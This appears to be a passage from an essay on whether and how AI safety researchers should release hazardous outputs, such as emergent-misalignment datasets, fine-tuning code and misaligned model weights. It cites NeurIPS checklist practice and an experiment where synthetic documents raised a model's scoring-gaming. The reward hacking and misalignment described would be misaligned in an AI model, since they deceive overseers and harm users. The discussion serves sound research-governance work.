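The third premise is that customs from other fields will work in machine learning. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because they thought AI researchers were borrowing too freely from computer security. After OpenAI delayed GPT-2, other teams published similar models and defended doing so with arguments long used for disclosing software flaws. They argued that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that obscurity gave no real protection.

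The arguments for disclosing flaws are often good ones for software. A company can usually repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes the problem completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He said that the only simple and completely effective defence was to give up master keys. Owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand.

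Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Attackers gain less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew, how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how easily it spreads. Solutions are often hard to spread when the weakness lies in people's habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and the public cannot be persuaded to stop recognising people by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse overall in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

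Emergent misalignment is a partial exception to that general verdict. A company that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers can change its training procedure for all of them at once, much as a software company issues an update. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested five such changes in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They wanted a defence that would prevent broad misalignment but still let the model answer coherently, learn ordinary tasks, and learn the narrow behaviour in the customer's data, even if that behaviour was bad. The best results came from mixing general examples of good behaviour into the customer's data, chosen by comparing how well an aligned model and a misaligned one predicted each text.

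This defence doesn't work on a downloaded model, because a person who wants a misaligned model will leave out the extra examples. So a file of bad medical advice is easier to defend against on a company's servers than on a private machine, although it is the same data hazard in both places.

Shevlane and Dafoe count the possibility that an attacker would discover the information independently as a reason for release, but not the possibility that another research team would publish it or that the literature already contains most of it. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" By this standard, the fact that anyone could get a chatbot to write a dataset is a legitimate reason to release it, but the fact that someone has already posted something similar is not.

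The rule is useful because without it, every team in a field could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is harder to accept when the material is already public, because a team deciding today whether to release another set of bad-advice questions can't undo the earlier releases and would protect nobody by withholding its own. The rule is more convincing for material that few people have published, such as instructions for concealment training, because the teams working now will determine what becomes normal.

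Another of Shevlane and Dafoe's ideas, the "Goldilocks zone", predicts who benefits from a release better than Bostrom's categories do. The people in this zone gain most because they are capable enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A scientific insight mainly helps very skilled people who had narrowly missed it. Code helps people with less skill, since experts could rewrite it from the paper, and weights help those who can't afford the training. Almost everyone can afford training that costs a few dollars, but few can afford to repeat pre-training, so releasing weights helps many more people when a model's faults come from pre-training.

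Their analysis is mainly about deliberate attacks, and they set aside the other benefits of science, most of which favour openness. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. The main remedy is then to repair the technology itself. This extension suits emergent misalignment better than the main analysis, because a developer who causes it by accident wants to fix it as soon as someone points it out.

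### Severity and benefit

A team could classify an output correctly, find a custom that works, and still not know whether to bother. Suppose that releasing an output raises the probability of some harm by Δp, and that the harm would cost H. Let D be the harm that defenders could prevent because of the release, and let B be its other benefits, such as scientific progress. The net value of the release is then

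B + D − Δp × H.

A category gives some idea of how a wrongdoer would use the output, which helps in estimating Δp, but one can't infer any of the other quantities from it. Two datasets can both be data hazards and add very different expected costs. One that raises the probability of a $1,000 loss by 10 percentage points would add an expected cost of $100, while one that raises the probability of a $1 billion loss by only 0.01 percentage points would add $100,000.

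In the two biological cases, a rule based on category alone, such as publishing ideas and withholding data, would have allowed the mousepox result and hidden the botulinum sequence. Lewis and colleagues lean towards the opposite decision on both. They think the worst outcome from the toxin was a new terrorist weapon that would have been difficult to make and spread, so at least limited disclosure may have been better. The worst outcome from mousepox was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilisation, so they think publishing that result needed a stronger justification.

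Nobody can fill in the formula precisely for a misaligned model, but rough estimates are often enough because the quantities can differ by factors of thousands. The formula also allows for doing nothing, which Bostrom often prefers. He describes his considerations as "not on their own determinative" of what to do in a particular case.

Classification still helps a team choose among precautions once it has decided that it needs some. A team that knows how the information would do harm can avoid precautions that don't address that harm. For example, a password in a README keeps out automated scrapers but doesn't stop a person who is trying to steal the files.

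### What NeurIPS asks authors

Many teams meet these questions on a form, and few work through them from first principles. One such form is the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires with every paper. If a paper lacks the checklist, the organisers reject it without review. Authors answer yes, no or N/A to each question and can add a short justification, which the reviewers see. Answering no or N/A generally carries no penalty.

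One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The accompanying advice on datasets is about unsafe images collected from the internet, so it is little help for a dataset of wrong medical answers. In Bostrom's terms, the question covers data hazards but not a dangerous idea, the emphasis a paper gives to a known one, or code that others could adapt.

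In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four large models on insecure code and had them answer questionnaires while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating in 19% of its answers before the training and 73% afterwards. A version trained on secure code did so in 48%. After the insecure-code training, answers also varied more when the researchers repeated a question. Costa and Vicente suggest that this training both pushes a model towards a nasty character and damages its general ability to keep characters distinct.

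They answered N/A to the safeguards question because they were not releasing any new high-risk models or scraped datasets, which is a fair answer to the question as worded. But they did release their fine-tuning code under a licence that allows almost any use, and directed readers to the original sources for the datasets. A reader with access to the same base models could use the code and datasets to make similar misaligned models. The risk is probably small, but their answer wasn't based on an assessment of it.

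Papers on other alignment topics show the same gaps. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) answers the safeguards question N/A, saying the project released no new artifacts "beyond code". *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also answers N/A, while acknowledging that "the general techniques could be misused". *DACE* (2026), which describes a safety-training method that uses an attacker model, answers yes. The team withheld the attacker's weights, removed operational details from its public archive of attacks, and requires anyone who wants the full archive to agree not to misuse it. The question prompted this careful response because the project had weights and data to protect.

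The NeurIPS form also has a question about negative social impacts of any kind, including misuse. Authors could discuss an idea or a piece of code there, and NeurIPS suggests publishing defences along with attacks. But it only requires authors to discuss such harms, and it expects many papers to be foundational work with no particular application. In their answer, Costa and Vicente mention the fragility of safety training but not misuse of their own code.

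The NeurIPS checklist also requires some reasonable way for others to reproduce or verify the results, though authors may restrict a model to registered users. Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, researchers should put safeguards on high-risk models and also provide the code, weights and settings that outsiders need to examine a project. Researchers who expose a security flaw are supposed to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This rule is hard to apply to emergent misalignment, which affects models from many developers, so there is no single owner to notify.

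Two recent or related rules fill part of the gap. NeurIPS (2026) now requires authors in its Evaluations and Datasets Track to attach machine-readable information about a dataset's limitations, its purpose and how they made it. This information is especially valuable for misalignment data that look harmless. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language processing conferences, counts code as a scientific artifact, along with data and models.

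A simple addition would be to ask authors what readers could make from the release that they couldn't easily make before, and roughly how much it would cost. Costa and Vicente could have answered this in two sentences. The same question would work for a script, a dataset or a paragraph describing a method, so authors wouldn't have to classify anything first.

### The case for releasing everything at the outset

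Some researchers think safety research should be more open than the rest of machine learning. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers often have to show that something will not happen. A model may pass every test its makers thought of and still fail in a way they missed, or it may behave well only because it is being tested. Outsiders therefore need to look for failures, and Navaie wants teams to release datasets, saved models and evaluation code from the start of a project.

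Navaie coded ten alignment papers for a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside adversarial test of its main claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the evidence is weak, and the statistical upper limit on the true share of papers citing such checks is about 28%. Even so, the checks are probably uncommon. They are especially important for model organisms, because several attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have produced different results.

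Navaie argues for openness but makes exceptions for information hazards, proposing four levels of release: fully public, public with dangerous details removed, restricted to vetted researchers, and delayed until the risk has fallen. A team that wants to restrict something would have to convene a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the misuse would be, whether some precaution would reduce the risk, which level of release applies and when to reconsider the decision. Its members would sign an entry in a public log. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

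These records are more informative than a category label because they cover quantities that the label leaves out. But the procedure requires a committee to withhold a file and not to post it, so a student with ten small adapters and a deadline will post them. Navaie has a reason for requiring teams to justify secrecy, since "information hazard" could otherwise become an excuse for hiding weak results. Still, the requirement should depend on the stakes, and a short conversation with one outside reviewer would be enough for most model organisms.

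### The case for private threat models and prior review

Others want some discussions of AI risk to stay private, including descriptions of how a future model might do harm, partly because models may learn from them. Anthropic trained models on invented documents that stated that its model Claude often games its scoring, but contained no demonstrations of it doing so. The largest model in the experiment then gamed its scoring about twice as often as before in artificial tests.

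There are good reasons to keep some such discussions public. Anthropic used up to 150 million tokens of these documents, far more than a few people could write about a single danger. Its ordinary later training removed the effect, and documents asserting that Claude never games its scoring reduced the behaviour. Private discussion would also exclude researchers outside the large laboratories, who might spot a mistake or find a solution.

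A released dataset is more worrying than an essay because it contains more text. If each of AuditBench's 560,000 synthetic documents averaged 500 tokens, they would total 280 million tokens, although they are divided among 14 behaviours and describe a fictional assistant. It seems reasonable to keep writing openly about familiar dangers and to be more careful with large synthetic datasets. Keeping work private is easier to justify when the danger it describes is new, hard to think of and unusually severe.

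A milder proposal is that researchers should show risky work to someone more experienced before they publish it. This takes little effort and can catch an irreversible mistake. Experienced researchers have objected that newcomers already worry too much about doing harm, and that having to ask permission can stop them from publishing at all. One person who had recommended such reviews later agreed, and thought that excessive caution had held back their own progress. A team releasing the weights of a deliberately misaligned model differs from a beginner with a speculative essay because the team knows what it has made and can describe the risk concretely.

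Biosecurity is a warning about how far caution can spread. People in biosecurity have complained that junior researchers can't find out which topics their seniors consider too dangerous to discuss, because explaining why might itself be dangerous. The junior researchers end up deferring to judgements they can't examine. Similarly, advocates who ask governments for expensive precautions can't fully explain what the precautions are for.

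### Who gains from secrecy

Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, thought that people with access to secrets naturally see publication as a threat to national security, because that access gives them status and is often the main source of their power. He argued that adopting openness unilaterally, at least in peacetime, would make a country stronger, even militarily.

The warning applies to AI companies, though they have different incentives from military officials. A company that withholds evidence of its model's misbehaviour may be protecting the public, its sales or both, and outsiders can't tell which. A research group that controls access to its models can also favour friends over competitors. Lewis and colleagues quote a scientist who wrote, in a comment on the botulinum case, that it is unethical to hold back research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives.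 An independent reviewer for access requests would reduce this problem.

Insiders can also be biased towards publishing. Bostrom notes that scholars tend to think their own field deserves support. An alignment researcher gets credit for a released model that others use and little credit for one in a locked repository. So Kantrowitz's argument doesn't justify trusting researchers whenever they choose openness. In both cases, it helps to consult someone who gains nothing from the decision.

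Bostrom thinks that perhaps the best reason for an uncompromising policy of openness is itself an information hazard. He calls it a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken a valuable but fragile norm of truthful reporting. If one team withholds its concealment prompts for good reasons, another may find it easier to withhold an embarrassing failure rate and give the same explanation. Teams can make that excuse harder to use by deciding separately whether to publish prompts and failure rates. A company could withhold the prompts that make its model misbehave and still publish how often the model did so, since customers and regulators need the rate and a saboteur can do little with it.
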